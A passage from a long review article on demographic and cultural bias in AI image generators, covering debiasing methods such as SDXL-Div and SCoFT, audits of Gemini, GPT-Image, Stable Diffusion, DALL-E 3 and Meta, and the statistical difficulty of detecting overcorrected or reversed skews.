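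A separate method, SDXL-Div, addresses sameness by training the generator further on varied photographs of real people. It cut the similarity among generated Middle Eastern faces from 0.61 to 0.41. In a survey experiment, Americans who saw six of the original generator's images of bearded men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards than people who saw no pictures. Those who saw SDXL-Div's more varied images gave lower estimates.

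### What people from other cultures asked for

For *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) held three online workshops in which 34 people from countries including Bangladesh, Kenya, Lebanon, Mexico and Nigeria generated pictures with Gemini and discussed the results. Most participants were specialists in culture or AI, so the group doesn't represent ordinary users.

Gemini almost always drew North American bacon and eggs when asked for a "standard breakfast". Most participants objected. Some accepted that a system needs a default when a request is vague, but not that the default should always be Western. One participant suggested showing doctors in a range of settings so that users could choose. Others wanted the system to use the person's location, which would replace one worldwide default with many local ones.

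The group sometimes disagreed about what counted as a stereotype. When the prompt named no place, children using technology appeared in a relaxed setting that looked like a museum. When participants changed the prompt to African children in a Congolese village, the children appeared in a more orderly group. A participant from South Africa thought this reflected everyday life in rural Africa, while one from Britain found the children "very regimented" and compared the picture to ones aid organisations used to distribute.

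For some cultures, the substitute was wrong. One participant, from Myanmar, had tried almost every AI platform for pictures of Rohingya culture and got faces and objects that looked nothing like it. Several people said that a system with too little knowledge of a culture should tell the user so and produce no image. A system that can't draw canjeero, a Somali flatbread, shouldn't offer Ethiopian injera in its place. Under this rule, the culture would still be missing from the pictures, but users would know why.

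### Training on pictures that residents choose

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues tried to replace stereotypes with better examples. They recruited people who had lived for at least five years in China, South Korea, India, Mexico or Nigeria, and asked each for 20 to 30 captioned pictures. The team used the resulting 150 to 200 pictures per country for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples.

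So few pictures carry a risk that the model will simply memorise them, so the team penalised copying. They also used Stable Diffusion's own stereotypes as examples of what to avoid. For each picture a resident had chosen, the original model generated several others with the same layout. Training then compared each new image with both kinds, using a measure D of how different two pictures look to a vision model:

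loss = max(D(new, chosen) − λD(new, stereotyped) + m, 0)

Here λ sets how much the stereotyped pictures count, and m is the margin by which the new image should be closer to the chosen picture than to the stereotyped one. With λ = 1 and m = 0.2, an image at a distance of 0.3 from the chosen picture and 0.7 from the stereotyped one has a loss of zero, so this part of the training doesn't change the model. An image at distances of 0.5 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.3, and training pushes the model towards the chosen picture.

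Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked pictures from the original model and three fine-tuned versions from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The full method improved the average rank from 2.98 to 1.91 for avoiding stereotypes and from 3.07 to 1.84 for representing the culture. Participants from every country except India preferred the full method. Those from India slightly favoured a version that had not learned from the stereotyped pictures.

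Liu and colleagues' main experiments don't measure whether fine-tuning on one culture, such as Korea's, changes pictures of others, such as Nigeria's. The closest evidence is a comparison with a standard collection of everyday photographs, in which the score rose from 4.40 to 4.82. Lower is better, so this suggests the model got slightly worse at general subjects. In the examples they show, the fine-tuned model also drew a more varied group for "a photo of a person", but they present this as a promising sign, not a measured result. Their stated aim was accuracy when the prompt names a culture, so the method may do little to change the default when the prompt doesn't name one.

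### Generators built outside the West

A generator could also depart from the Western default because its developer trained it on different data. Liu and colleagues report that training on millions of local pictures and captions improved how ERNIE-ViLG 2.0, from China, and Japanese Stable Diffusion depict Chinese and Japanese culture. Few other cultures have enough material online for developers to do the same.

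If such a generator drew mostly East Asian people for "a doctor", it would have a different default, not an inverted bias in the sense used here, because nobody had corrected a Western skew in it.

Generators built in China can still default to American imagery. Three of the five generators in *Exposing Blindspots*, Qwen-Image, HiDream-I1 and NextStep-1, come from Chinese companies, yet all three share the American default that the study found when prompts named no country. Likeness to pictures of the United States averaged 0.89 and barely varied between the five models. A score of 1 would mean that the two sets fell into the same visual categories in the same proportions. In all five models, pictures with no country named also leaned towards modern scenes, as the American ones did, while pictures of China showed no clear lean either way.

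The researchers wrote their prompts in English, and Chinese prompts might have given a different result. They also compared whole pictures, including food, buildings and landscapes, so their scores don't show how many of the people looked East Asian.

### Before-and-after cases from Meta

The best-known reports of a non-Western stereotype in a commercial image generator concern Meta's in spring 2024. Nieman Lab (2024) quotes a TechCrunch test by Ivan Mehta, who found that about three or four of every five Indian men in Meta's pictures wore a turban and estimated that at most one man in 15 does so in Delhi. With one in 15 as the target, the signed gap is between +53 and +73 percentage points. TechRadar's *Generative AI bias may be far worse than we thought* adds that Sikhs, many of whom wear turbans, made up about 3.4% of Delhi's population in the 2011 census. These figures cover only Delhi,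 but no plausible national figure would close a gap that large.

Meta probably had some diversity measure in place that spring, since its generator had drawn Black popes two months earlier, but nothing in these reports connects it to the turbans. The prompt "Indian men" already specified the group, so a correction that varies people on vague prompts should not have applied. The model could have learned to associate Indian men with turbans from skewed captions, without any correction.

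A reporter for The Verge found similar additions in images from Meta's generator in April 2024. It gave South Asian women something like a bindi and a sari that the prompt hadn't specified, according to a report collected in the AI Incident Database. For the broader label "Asian women," it defaulted to young, light-skinned East Asian women.

The same reporter came closest to a direct before-and-after observation. Meta's generator had been making everyone Asian even when the prompt specified another race. The Verge's follow-up the next day, *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024), says the reporter "briefly had the opposite problem". Meta may have rushed out a fix or a block after the first story, but the timing alone doesn't establish that. The original fault also wasn't a Western default, and if the generator was refusing requests for Asian people, it produced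 no new pictures that could show a reversed skew.

There is therefore very little direct evidence that a correction has replaced a Western default with another stereotype. None of the tests of commercial generators described here compares the same prompts with a debiasing instruction switched on and off. SCoFT and SDXL-Div do allow before-and-after comparisons, and both made the pictures less stereotyped, but their developers designed them to do that. Corrections that only add ethnic labels or equalise group shares are not designed to reduce stereotyping, and nobody in these studies measured how they affect the clothes, houses and faces that come with the labels.

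## Which way do recent image generators lean?

Most audits from 2025 and 2026 measured which way a generator's pictures lean, but could not compare the generator with and without its correction. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) tested the late January 2026 versions of two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (also known as Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each generator made 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200 across both systems. DeepFace, an open-source face analysis program, then estimated each person's gender, race and age.

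| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

Against a target of 50%, Gemini overrepresents women by 44 percentage points and GPT-Image-1.5 underrepresents them by 21. The GPT-Image-1.5 result depends heavily on which synonyms the prompts use. Overall, 70.6% of the people it drew were men, but the share would have been 85% without the prompts that used "someone".

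The two generators hardly differed on race. DeepFace labeled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% of those in GPT-Image-1.5's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images, and 38 Black and six Asian people in GPT-Image-1.5's. Gemini's images therefore lean the opposite way from the old pattern on gender but still follow it on race. They also skew young, with an average estimated age of 26.5, compared with 31.7 for GPT-Image-1.5.

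Gemini's people had darker measured skin on average than GPT-Image-1.5's, but makeup may explain part of the difference. About nine in ten of GPT-Image-1.5's people fell into the two lightest of six skin types, while Gemini's spread further into the middle of the scale. Gemini also drew far more women, and the women in these pictures often wore blush and warm-toned makeup, which darkens the measured colour.

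### Is Gemini's surplus of women an overcorrection?

Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew in its training data. This is conjecture, because auditors of commercial systems see only the images and rarely know what correction, if any, the developer made.

The race results fit the conjecture poorly. OpenAI's correction for DALL-E 2 added race as well as gender, and race was the most conspicuous attribute Gemini varied in 2024. If Balestrio is right, Google kept a strong correction for gender but had almost none for race, at least on these prompts. That is possible after the 2024 scandal, but Google has not said it did this.

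Generators can also overrepresent women without a correction. When OpenAI first tested DALL-E 3, before it tuned the instructions for diversity, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. Gemini's output is similar. Developers train generators to make pictures that users like, so a preference for attractive young women could produce this mix. Nobody has tested whether a correction or this preference explains Gemini's output.

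In *T2I-BiasBench*, Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026) found another large surplus of women in images from a Google model. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for "a doctor performing surgery in a hospital", and all 15 images showed women. For the same prompt, 91% of the 100 images from Koala Lightning, a small open model, showed men. The researchers write that Gemini "over-corrects".

Fifteen images are too few to establish the exact share. A generator that drew women 82% of the time would produce 15 women in a row about once in 20 attempts. But even 82% would be far above the 22% of US surgeons who are women, so the surplus is probably real. Its cause is less clear, because if Gemini draws a woman for "a person" 99% of the time, its female surgeons may follow from that default rather than from a correction aimed at medicine.

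One result in the same study conflicts with Balestrio's on race. Asked for a fashion magazine cover featuring "the most beautiful person in the world", Gemini produced 15 images spread almost evenly over four ethnic groups. Perhaps some correction for race responds to words like "beautiful" but not to "a person", much as DALL-E 3 varied "a group of rich people" but not "rich people". This is only a guess, because there were so few images.

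### Occupations in open models

Open generators have mostly kept their earlier lean toward men. *Newer Is Not Fairer* tested four versions of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, with five phrasings per occupation and 20 images per phrasing from each version, for a total of 8,000 images. DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people as men. The share was 77% in the two oldest versions, rose to 81% in Stable Diffusion XL and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest. But the newest version also drew 98% of pilots as men, up from 80–88% in the earlier ones, and had the highest share of white people of the four, at 62%.

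The almost entirely male programmers (97–100%) came only from these four models. In a small side test, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 drew men in 16 of 20 pictures of programmers (80%). That is close to the actual share of men among US programmers (78%), but with only 20 pictures, the estimate could be off by nearly 20 points either way.

The Stable Diffusion models also drew too many men in jobs that women have traditionally held. Across ten such occupations, 57.6% of the people were men. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of those in Stable Diffusion XL's pictures. This surplus of male stylists more likely comes from a general male default, strong enough to override what the model learned about hair stylists, than from an overcorrection. An auditor might still mistake it for an overcorrection because it goes against the stereotype of the job. A skew against a stereotype is therefore weak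 evidence that a model was corrected.

Other audits found that generators follow the workforce more closely. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), the share of men in generated images was about 12 percentage points higher than in the US workforce for stereotypically male jobs, but close to the real figures for stereotypically female jobs. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney depicted a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations. Seven of those are majority-female in the United States, and one, newscaster, is majority-male. Official statistics give no share for the other three (model, florist and cheerleader).

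### German prompts and German statistics

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) compared five generators on 151 occupations in English and German. Its 21,140 images came from plain prompts such as "a photo of the face of an accountant", paraphrases that describe the work without naming the job, and requests for groups. The team labeled the faces with FairFace, as Wan's team did for DoFaiR.

| Generator | Gender lean | White, English prompts | White, German prompts |
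|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | Even | 43% | 46% |
| Midjourney v6.1 | Male | 70% | 81% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | Male | 68% | 97% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Female | 87% | 94% |
| Playground v2.5 | Male | 91% | 88% |

FLUX.1-dev, like Gemini, leans female on gender and defaults strongly to white on race. It is an open model that anyone can run without prompt revision, so words added to the user's request can't explain the result. Its developer might still have made a correction by adjusting the training data.

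Changing the language of the prompt sometimes affected the race of the people depicted more than changing the generator did. The share of white people in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's images rose from 68% to 97% when the prompts were in German. A user in Germany could reasonably expect more white people than a user elsewhere, but at 97% the images show almost no one of any other race.

The effect on gender is harder to interpret. German prompts seemed to reduce the skew in most categories of work. In construction and maintenance, for example, the share of women was 30% with German prompts and 14% with English ones. But the German prompts included feminine job titles such as "Buchhalterin" (female accountant), which may have raised the share of women. With the masculine titles that German traditionally uses for everyone, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated more than 80% men.

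Klassert and colleagues also compared the images with figures from Germany's Federal Employment Agency, although the match between the 151 job titles and the agency's broad sectors was approximate. In technical and engineering jobs, every generator except Playground v2.5 drew a smaller share of men than the German workforce contains. Across all sectors, the team found no sign that the generators exaggerated the gender imbalance in German employment, whereas earlier studies using US data had found exaggeration. The generators still drew mostly men in technical jobs, with only 26% women across all five for English prompts, so women can be over-represented there relative to the German workforce and still make up less than half.

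Visitors to the project's website compared pairs of generators and voted on which was less biased. DALL-E 3 came first and FLUX.1-dev fourth. Klassert and colleagues infer that people don't much care which way a gender skew runs, since FLUX.1-dev's surplus of women did not help its rating. But FLUX.1-dev also drew very few people who were not white, and voters may have marked it down for that. The 459 comparisons, spread over five generators and two languages, can't separate the effect of the gender skew from that of the racial skew.

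### Language models lean differently on race

Language models that describe people in words don't have the same default toward white people. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared workers invented by four such models, across 41 occupations, with US employment data. On average, white workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12. Women were modestly over-represented. In one extreme case, a model from the French company Mistral over-represented Asian people among biologists by 87 points.

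The four average gaps add up to −11 rather than zero, probably because US statistics also count Hispanic workers under a race. This double counting would inflate the deficit of white workers, but it can't account for most of that deficit.

The study tested only text, but its result is relevant to images when a language model rewrites the prompt before the image generator receives it. If the language model specifies race, it may reduce the share of white people in the images; otherwise, the racial mix depends on the image generator's defaults. The same commercial system could therefore produce nearly all white people for one prompt and too few for another.

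### Conflicting results for DALL-E 3

Audits of DALL-E 3 disagree more than audits of any other generator. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations into five groups by the share of women in Finnish employment statistics. DALL-E 3 drew too few women in all five. Even for jobs where more than 90% of workers are women, they appeared in less than half of its pictures. Ideogram, another commercial generator, stayed within the real range in every group. It drew 98% women in the group with the highest share of women, 48% in the balanced group and 8% in the group with the lowest share, so an image generator can evidently match the gender balance of a country's occupations closely.

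These are the shares of women that different teams got from DALL-E 3:

| Source | Subject | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Critical care doctors for adults | 78% |
| Klassert and colleagues | 151 occupations, English and German | About 50% |
| *The Digital Mirror* | Finnish jobs with over 90% women | 47% |
| OpenAI | People such as "a happy person" or "a doctor" | At most 14% |
| *The Digital Mirror* | Finnish jobs with a balanced workforce | 3% |

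These results conflict on whether DALL-E 3 generates too many women or too few, and no single target would make them all look fair. Differences in subject explain some of the spread, but they should not produce a 75-point gap between critical care and the balanced Finnish jobs. Prompt revision is a plausible cause of the rest. ChatGPT's instructions changed over time and affected some wordings but not others, and none of the outside teams could see them. It is therefore unsafe to say that DALL-E 3 has an inverted bias in general, since it showed one in some tests and a severe form of the old skew in others.

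The 2025 study of doctors in *Generative AI in Medicine* tested an older model, DALL-E 2. The researchers made 100 pictures for each of 19 specialties with prompts such as "An American [specialty name]", and four medical residents had to agree on each person's perceived gender. Women were over-represented in seven specialties and under-represented in six. In the three largest of those six, the deficits were 18 percentage points in internal medicine, 18 in family medicine and 27 in paediatrics. Patients are more likely to see doctors in these three fields than in most others, so counting specialties makes the generator look more balanced than it was.

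Another comparison used doctors in training, more of whom are women. Against that target, DALL-E 2 drew too few women in 12 of the 19 specialties, by 10 to 36 percentage points. At the time, it had a correction meant to match the world's population, yet women were a minority in its images of 17 specialties. The word "American" may have changed how that correction worked, or the job titles may have outweighed the words the correction added.

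### Making pictures "funnier"

*Humor as a window into generative AI bias*, which PsyPost describes, tested how ChatGPT changes images when asked to make them funnier. Roger Saumure, who wrote the paper with Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni, had noticed odd changes when they made such requests. A white man driving a car, for example, became an obese man in oversized glasses. For the test, two assistants who did not know the hypothesis entered 150 prompts about everyday activities, then asked for a funnier version of each image. They did this twice, producing 600 images.

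In the funnier versions, racial minorities and women became rarer. Older people, people with high body weight and people with poor eyesight became more common, often as caricatures. The researchers had expected the opposite for race and gender, since research on humour suggests jokes tend to reinforce stereotypes about minorities.

Saumure's explanation is political. Companies are criticised for racist and sexist pictures, so they correct for those and may overcorrect, while they do little about weight, age or disability. He predicts that the protected groups will vary by culture, with Hindi prompts, for instance, producing more caution in how Muslims are depicted.

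Only 9.8% of the original pictures showed women, about 41 points below the US average of 50.5%, so the system doesn't seem to overcorrect the number of women. None showed a person of high body weight, against an average of 73.6%. (PsyPost's quotation gives the two averages in the wrong order.) The explanation makes more sense as a claim about ridicule. The system may avoid making fun of women and minorities, and so leave them out when a user asks for comedy. That safety measure would unintentionally make the existing shortage of women worse.

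Learned associations could produce the same pattern without any such measure. Cartoons and comic photographs often use stock figures such as a fat man or an old person with thick glasses. A generator trained on them might draw these figures whenever a prompt mentions humour, and if most of them are white men, other people will become rarer. The number of heavy people could also only rise, because none appeared in the original pictures.

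The researchers traced most of the shift to how DALL-E handled the prompts rather than to the descriptions ChatGPT wrote. This is slight evidence for learned associations as the cause, because OpenAI's known diversity correction for DALL-E 3 works through ChatGPT's text, but a safety measure inside the image generator could also be responsible. Asking for sadder or more dramatic versions of the same pictures would help distinguish the two explanations, since those requests are unlikely to produce mockery. If minorities became rarer in those versions too, avoiding ridicule would not explain the shift.

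### Newer generators

Audits of how often each group appears when the prompt doesn't specify one tend to lag behind new releases. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) appeared late in the year but tests its method on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Imagen 4 Fast and FLUX.1 Schnell, all of which have successors or newer rivals. Two larger studies cover newer generators such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, but their main results concern how the pictures portray people rather than how often each group appears.

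*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 image generators. None of the prompts mentioned looks, and most named a group, a sex and a job, such as a Nigerian female lawyer. The team scored the faces with automated measures of attractiveness and had 550 US adults rate a sample. In every generator, faces from prompts for white people scored higher on both main automated measures than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people.

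These measures might themselves favour white faces, so the team also applied them to photographs of real people. The white–Black difference was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs but 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated faces, so the generators seem to add to the difference. Only equalising the number of white and Black people would not remove this added difference.

This study also shows how hard it is to track a bias from one release to the next. OpenAI's faces were rated more attractive than photographs, and the average gap across the team's three automated measures shrank by almost half between GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2. In human ratings, the gap shrank only slightly. For Midjourney, the automated gap shrank between versions 6 and 8, while the gap in human ratings grew. Alvero and colleagues note that a new release can change the training data, filters, tuning and architecture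 all at once, so they can't attribute a difference between versions to any one of these changes.

In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) gave image generators ambiguous stories about two people. One story doesn't say whether a truck driver or an optometrist fails to help. The generators illustrated each story as a photograph, a storyboard and a four-panel comic, and the researchers judged whether each picture followed the stereotype, reversed it or stayed neutral. They report that the share of stereotyped pictures from commercial generators rose from 26% in photographs to 44% in comics.

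They conclude that comics bring out more bias, but the reversed stereotypes rose as well. The paper gives the stereotyped and neutral shares, and the remainder is the reversed share. For English prompts, the results were these:

| Generator and format | Follows stereotype | Reverses stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2, photograph | 18% | 15% |
| GPT-Image-2, storyboard | 29% | 36% |
| GPT-Image-2, comic | 40% | 43% |
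| Nano Banana 2, photograph | 17% | 10% |
| Nano Banana 2, storyboard | 35% | 23% |
| Nano Banana 2, comic | 45% | 36% |

A comic has to show who did what, so fewer pictures can stay neutral and more either follow or reverse the stereotype. GPT-Image-2's English comics reversed the stereotype about as often as they followed it, while Nano Banana 2 leaned towards the stereotype in every format. Each figure is based on fewer than 75 pictures, so the small differences may be due to chance. GPT-Image-2's comics were less balanced in Korean, where 49% followed the stereotype and 37% reversed it.

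Some of the comics seem to show traces of a correction. In one, the narration explains that an employer turned a man down "not only because of his facial tattoos". In another, an unfriendly Christian neighbour makes peace with a Buddhist one. Training against offensive content could have produced these endings, but so could the many moral tales in the training data, and the pictures alone aren't enough to tell which did.

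## Why is a reversed skew hard to measure?

Suppose 80% of the doctors a generator draws are men, and after a correction 80% are women. The skew has reversed, but several of the scores researchers use most often would not change.

### Scores without a direction

One of them is Shannon entropy, the measure of diversity that Huang's team used. It runs from 0, when every image shows the same group, to 1 bit for an even split between two groups. For shares p and 1 − p, it is

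H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Shannon entropy is the same for a skew and its reverse. For 80% men it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits, and for 80% women the two terms just swap places. The absolute distance from an even split doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since 80% and 20% are both 30 percentage points from 50%. The signed gap, a group's share minus its target, does show the reversal. With a target of 50%, the gap for women goes from −30 to +30 percentage points.

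A partial overshoot can even look like progress:

| Women in the images | Entropy (bits) | Distance from 50% | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 40 | −40 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 30 | −30 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 20 | +20 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 30 | +30 |

A correction that raised the share of women from 10% to 70% would halve the distance from an even split and nearly double the entropy. Its developers could report improvement on both scores without noticing that men were now under-represented.

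Recent tests of corrections still rely on such scores. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) uses entropy. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, which is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) averages the share of the more common gender across 83 occupations. Its correction lowered this average from 83% to 79% with Stable Diffusion XL, but the average can't show whether any occupation switched from mostly men to mostly women. The test also used only ten images per occupation, and with so few, even a perfectly balanced generator would average about 62% rather than 50%.

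Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, give some idea of how often entropy misses a shift. They compared fast image generators with the slower models they replace, recording details that the prompt left open, such as the colour of a car. Changes in entropy usually tracked the overall shift in colours. But in 67 of 1,152 comparisons, entropy hardly moved even though the two models' colour distributions differed by at least 30 percentage points, though sampling noise may explain some of that difference. The signed changes also revealed differences in direction that a single distance would not have shown. Two of the fast models drew fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while a third did the opposite.

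Signed measures do exist. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the generated share minus the ideal share, which is the same as the signed gap. *BiasIG* (2026) also uses direction, but it compares two kinds of prompt, for instance to see whether a model draws too many white people for both "rich" and "poor" prompts, rather than comparing a model before and after a correction.

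### Averages that cancel

Signed gaps can also mislead, because positive and negative ones cancel when an auditor averages them. Pooling the images that Balestrio generated with Gemini and GPT-Image-1.5 gives 61.5% women, a gap of +11.5 points against a target of 50%. That suggests a mild surplus of women, but the separate gaps are +43.7 points for one generator and −20.6 for the other.

Averaging can also hide a reversal within one generator. Suppose the gap for women is −30 points in each of ten technical occupations and +30 in each of ten caring occupations. The average gap is zero, and it stays zero if a correction reverses all twenty. Averaging the gaps without their signs gives 30 points both times, which shows the size of the skew but not the reversal. Detecting the reversal requires a separate signed gap for each generator and prompt.

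### Wording that changes the sign

Against the same target, GPT-Image-1.5's gap for women was +22.5 points for prompts with "someone" and −49.2 points for prompts with "a human being". An auditor who switched from "a human being" one year to "someone" the next would record a large reversal even if the model had not changed.

*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) also found markedly different gender shares in Stable Diffusion's images for near-synonyms such as "an individual" and "one person". Stable Diffusion doesn't rewrite prompts, so hidden rewriting can't be the only reason that small changes in wording affect the gender shares.

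Wording seems to matter less for other attributes. In the colour tests by Yin and colleagues, differences between objects accounted for about 18% of the variation in the shift, while differences between the four sentence templates accounted for about 3%. An auditor testing images of people needs to choose several phrasings before seeing any images and report a separate result for each.

### Faces that classifiers misread

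An audit of thousands of images normally relies on a classifier to assign a perceived gender or race to each face. If the classifier mislabels one group more often than another, the measured skew can be in the opposite direction from the real one.

Suppose that a generator draws 54% women, and that the classifier recognises 85% of women and 97% of men. It will count as women 85% of the women and 3% of the men:

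0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.03 = 0.473

Against a target of 50%, a surplus of 4 points has become a deficit of nearly 3.

Teo and colleagues measured such errors by comparing automatic classifiers' labels with human labels for about 9,000 faces from each of two face generators and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. One classifier was about 97% accurate, yet its estimate of a gender's share was off by 5% of the true value. Three earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%, smaller than that error.

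The team's remedy, called CLEAM, works backwards from the classifier's known error rates. If it recognises a fraction a of women and b of men, and reports a share m of women, then

true share = (m − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

In the example, (0.473 − 0.03) / 0.82 gives back 0.54. On the researchers' own data, CLEAM cut the 5% error to 0.6%.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. Teo and colleagues measured these rates on photographs and applied them to generated faces. This worked well in their tests but might not work for a generator with a very different style. They also dealt only with attributes with two values. Correcting for race would require an error rate for every pair of groups that the classifier might confuse.

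A diversity correction can change the classifier's error rate. Balestrio cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit in which commercial classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misread the gender of more than 30% of darker-skinned women. The companies later narrowed the difference substantially. Suppose an auditor uses a classifier that mistakes 30% of darker-skinned women for men and makes no other errors, and a correction has raised the share of women to 60%, half of them darker-skinned. The classifier would recognise all of the lighter-skinned women (30% of the images) and 70% of the darker-skinned women (21% of the images). It would therefore report 51% women, and the auditor would see an almost even split instead of a 10-point overshoot.

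### Skin tone under studio lighting

Some auditors measure skin tone as well as race, because racial categories are crude and vary from place to place. The Monk Skin Tone scale has ten reference shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). It covers dark skin better than the older six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist designed to describe how skin reacts to the sun.

A program can only measure the colour of the pixels, and image generators often produce warm, cinematic light. According to studies that Balestrio cites, lighting, camera and background can shift the measured skin tone of the same face by more than one step on the Monk scale.

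Balestrio's procedure tries to remove the effect of lighting before it measures the skin. A program first evens out the contrast. It then treats the brightest part of the background as white and shifts the colours of the whole image accordingly. Next it locates the face and excludes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. It sorts the remaining skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour and averages the largest ones, using as many as it needs to cover at least 36% of the skin. Finally, it picks the shade on the scale closest to that average.

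This correction assumes that the brightest part of the background is white. With a cream wall, the program would overcorrect. It also cannot correct for make-up, because blush sits on the cheeks it measures.

For the prompt "a person", skin tone averaged 5.1 on the Monk scale in Gemini's images and 3.5 in GPT-Image-1.5's. Leftover lighting effects and the make-up on Gemini's many women could account for much of this 1.6-step difference, so it may not reflect a racial correction.

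### Too few images

A generator's output varies by chance, so any measured share has a margin of error. For a share p in n images, the 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When the share is near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points for 20 images, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

To demonstrate an inversion, an auditor has to show which group was overrepresented both before and after the correction, which is harder than showing that something changed. Suppose women make up 38% of 100 images without the correction and 57% of 100 images with it. The rise of 19 points is too large to plausibly be chance. But the true share with the correction could be anywhere from 47% to 67%, so the correction may have just reached its target of 50%. With 400 images and the same share, the range would be 52% to 62%, and the surplus of women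 would be clear.

Few studies define in advance how large a gap counts as a failure. Smith and colleagues found that most of the literature either sets no target or sets one without a tolerance. They cite several exceptions, including a study that found only 8 of 43 occupations within 5 points of US workforce figures. Testing for a gap that small requires large samples. Even if a group's true share of a generator's images were exactly at a 50% target, a sample of 100 images would miss the target by more than 5 points more than a quarter of the time.

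Chance distorts directionless distances more than signed gaps. A signed gap is as likely to come out too high as too low, but a distance can't be negative, so random differences always push it up. Yin and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models with identical behaviour, using 64 images from each. The raw distance falsely indicated a shift in 98% of these comparisons. Subtracting the distance expected from chance alone removed most of the inflation, but still gave a false alarm in 56% of them.

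A signed test solved the problem. It used half of the images to identify which categories had gained and which had lost, then checked whether the same categories had gained and lost in the other half. Random shifts seldom repeat, so the false alarm rate fell to 5%, about the level that researchers conventionally accept.

### Products that change between tests

To attribute a reversed skew to a correction, an auditor has to compare the same model with and without that correction. Outsiders can't switch off a correction in a closed product, so they usually compare outputs from different dates or different models.

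An auditor might find 35% women in a generator's images in January and 60% in June, with enough images to rule out chance. The skew has reversed, but the company may have added a correction, replaced the model or rewritten the instructions for prompt revision. Balestrio warned that the results might not hold for later versions of the two generators.

Prompt revision makes this harder because an auditor who can't see the revised prompt doesn't know what the image generator was asked to draw. Urman's team got around this by giving revised prompts to open generators, but that works only while companies disclose those prompts, and xAI has stopped. In its thinking mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 can also search the web while generating an image, so the same request could yield different pictures on different days if the search results change.

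OpenAI warns in the system card for its video generator, Sora, that "overcorrections can be equally harmful", according to a news report collected in the AI Incident Database. A company representative said that OpenAI was studying how to adjust users' prompts to make the videos less biased. The company declined to give details, so outsiders can't test whether those adjustments overcorrect.

### Why culture is harder still

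Culture lacks the countable categories, however crude, that auditors can use for gender and race. Kiden and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and found that many never define culture. Most use a stand-in such as nationality, and some use food, clothing or festivals, but few combine several kinds.

The result can depend on which stand-in an auditor counts. If a correction replaces bacon and eggs with local breakfasts but leaves every table in an American kitchen, the auditor will find a large change by counting dishes but none by counting kitchens.

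A Western default also has no single opposite. With two genders, too many images of one means too few of the other. But if American living rooms fall from 80 to 20 of every 100 images, the other 80 could show rooms from forty countries or near-copies of one Moroccan courtyard. The signed gap for American rooms would be the same either way.

Many automated audits avoid sorting images into categories by using a model such as CLIP to measure how similar the images are. But according to research that Balestrio cites, CLIP treats white men as the norm and associates being American with being white. Suppose a correction changes only the ethnicity of a family picnicking in an American suburb. CLIP might rate the new picture as less American, and the audit would then record a move away from the Western default even though the culture shown hadn't changed.

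Human judges don't fully solve the problem. Kiden and colleagues cite research in which automatic scores disagreed with people's perceptions, but people's judgements were often hard to repeat. Participants in their workshops thought that an auditor could measure some things, such as whether an object is present or a historical fact is correct, but that other parts of culture couldn't be quantified. A participant from Switzerland found all the generated images "unsettling" but couldn't explain why. Others worried that an assessment that relied on measurable features could be rigged.

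In the researchers' method, evaluators judge pictures of their own culture. Before generating anything, they write down what a picture should and should not contain. They then generate at least three images per model with a fixed prompt, assess each one against their notes and discuss the results with others from the same culture. Three images are far too few to estimate how often a feature appears. But because evaluators write down their expectations first, they can't adjust them afterwards to fit the pictures. They can also recognise a new stereotype that no counting scheme had included.

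### What OpenAI measures

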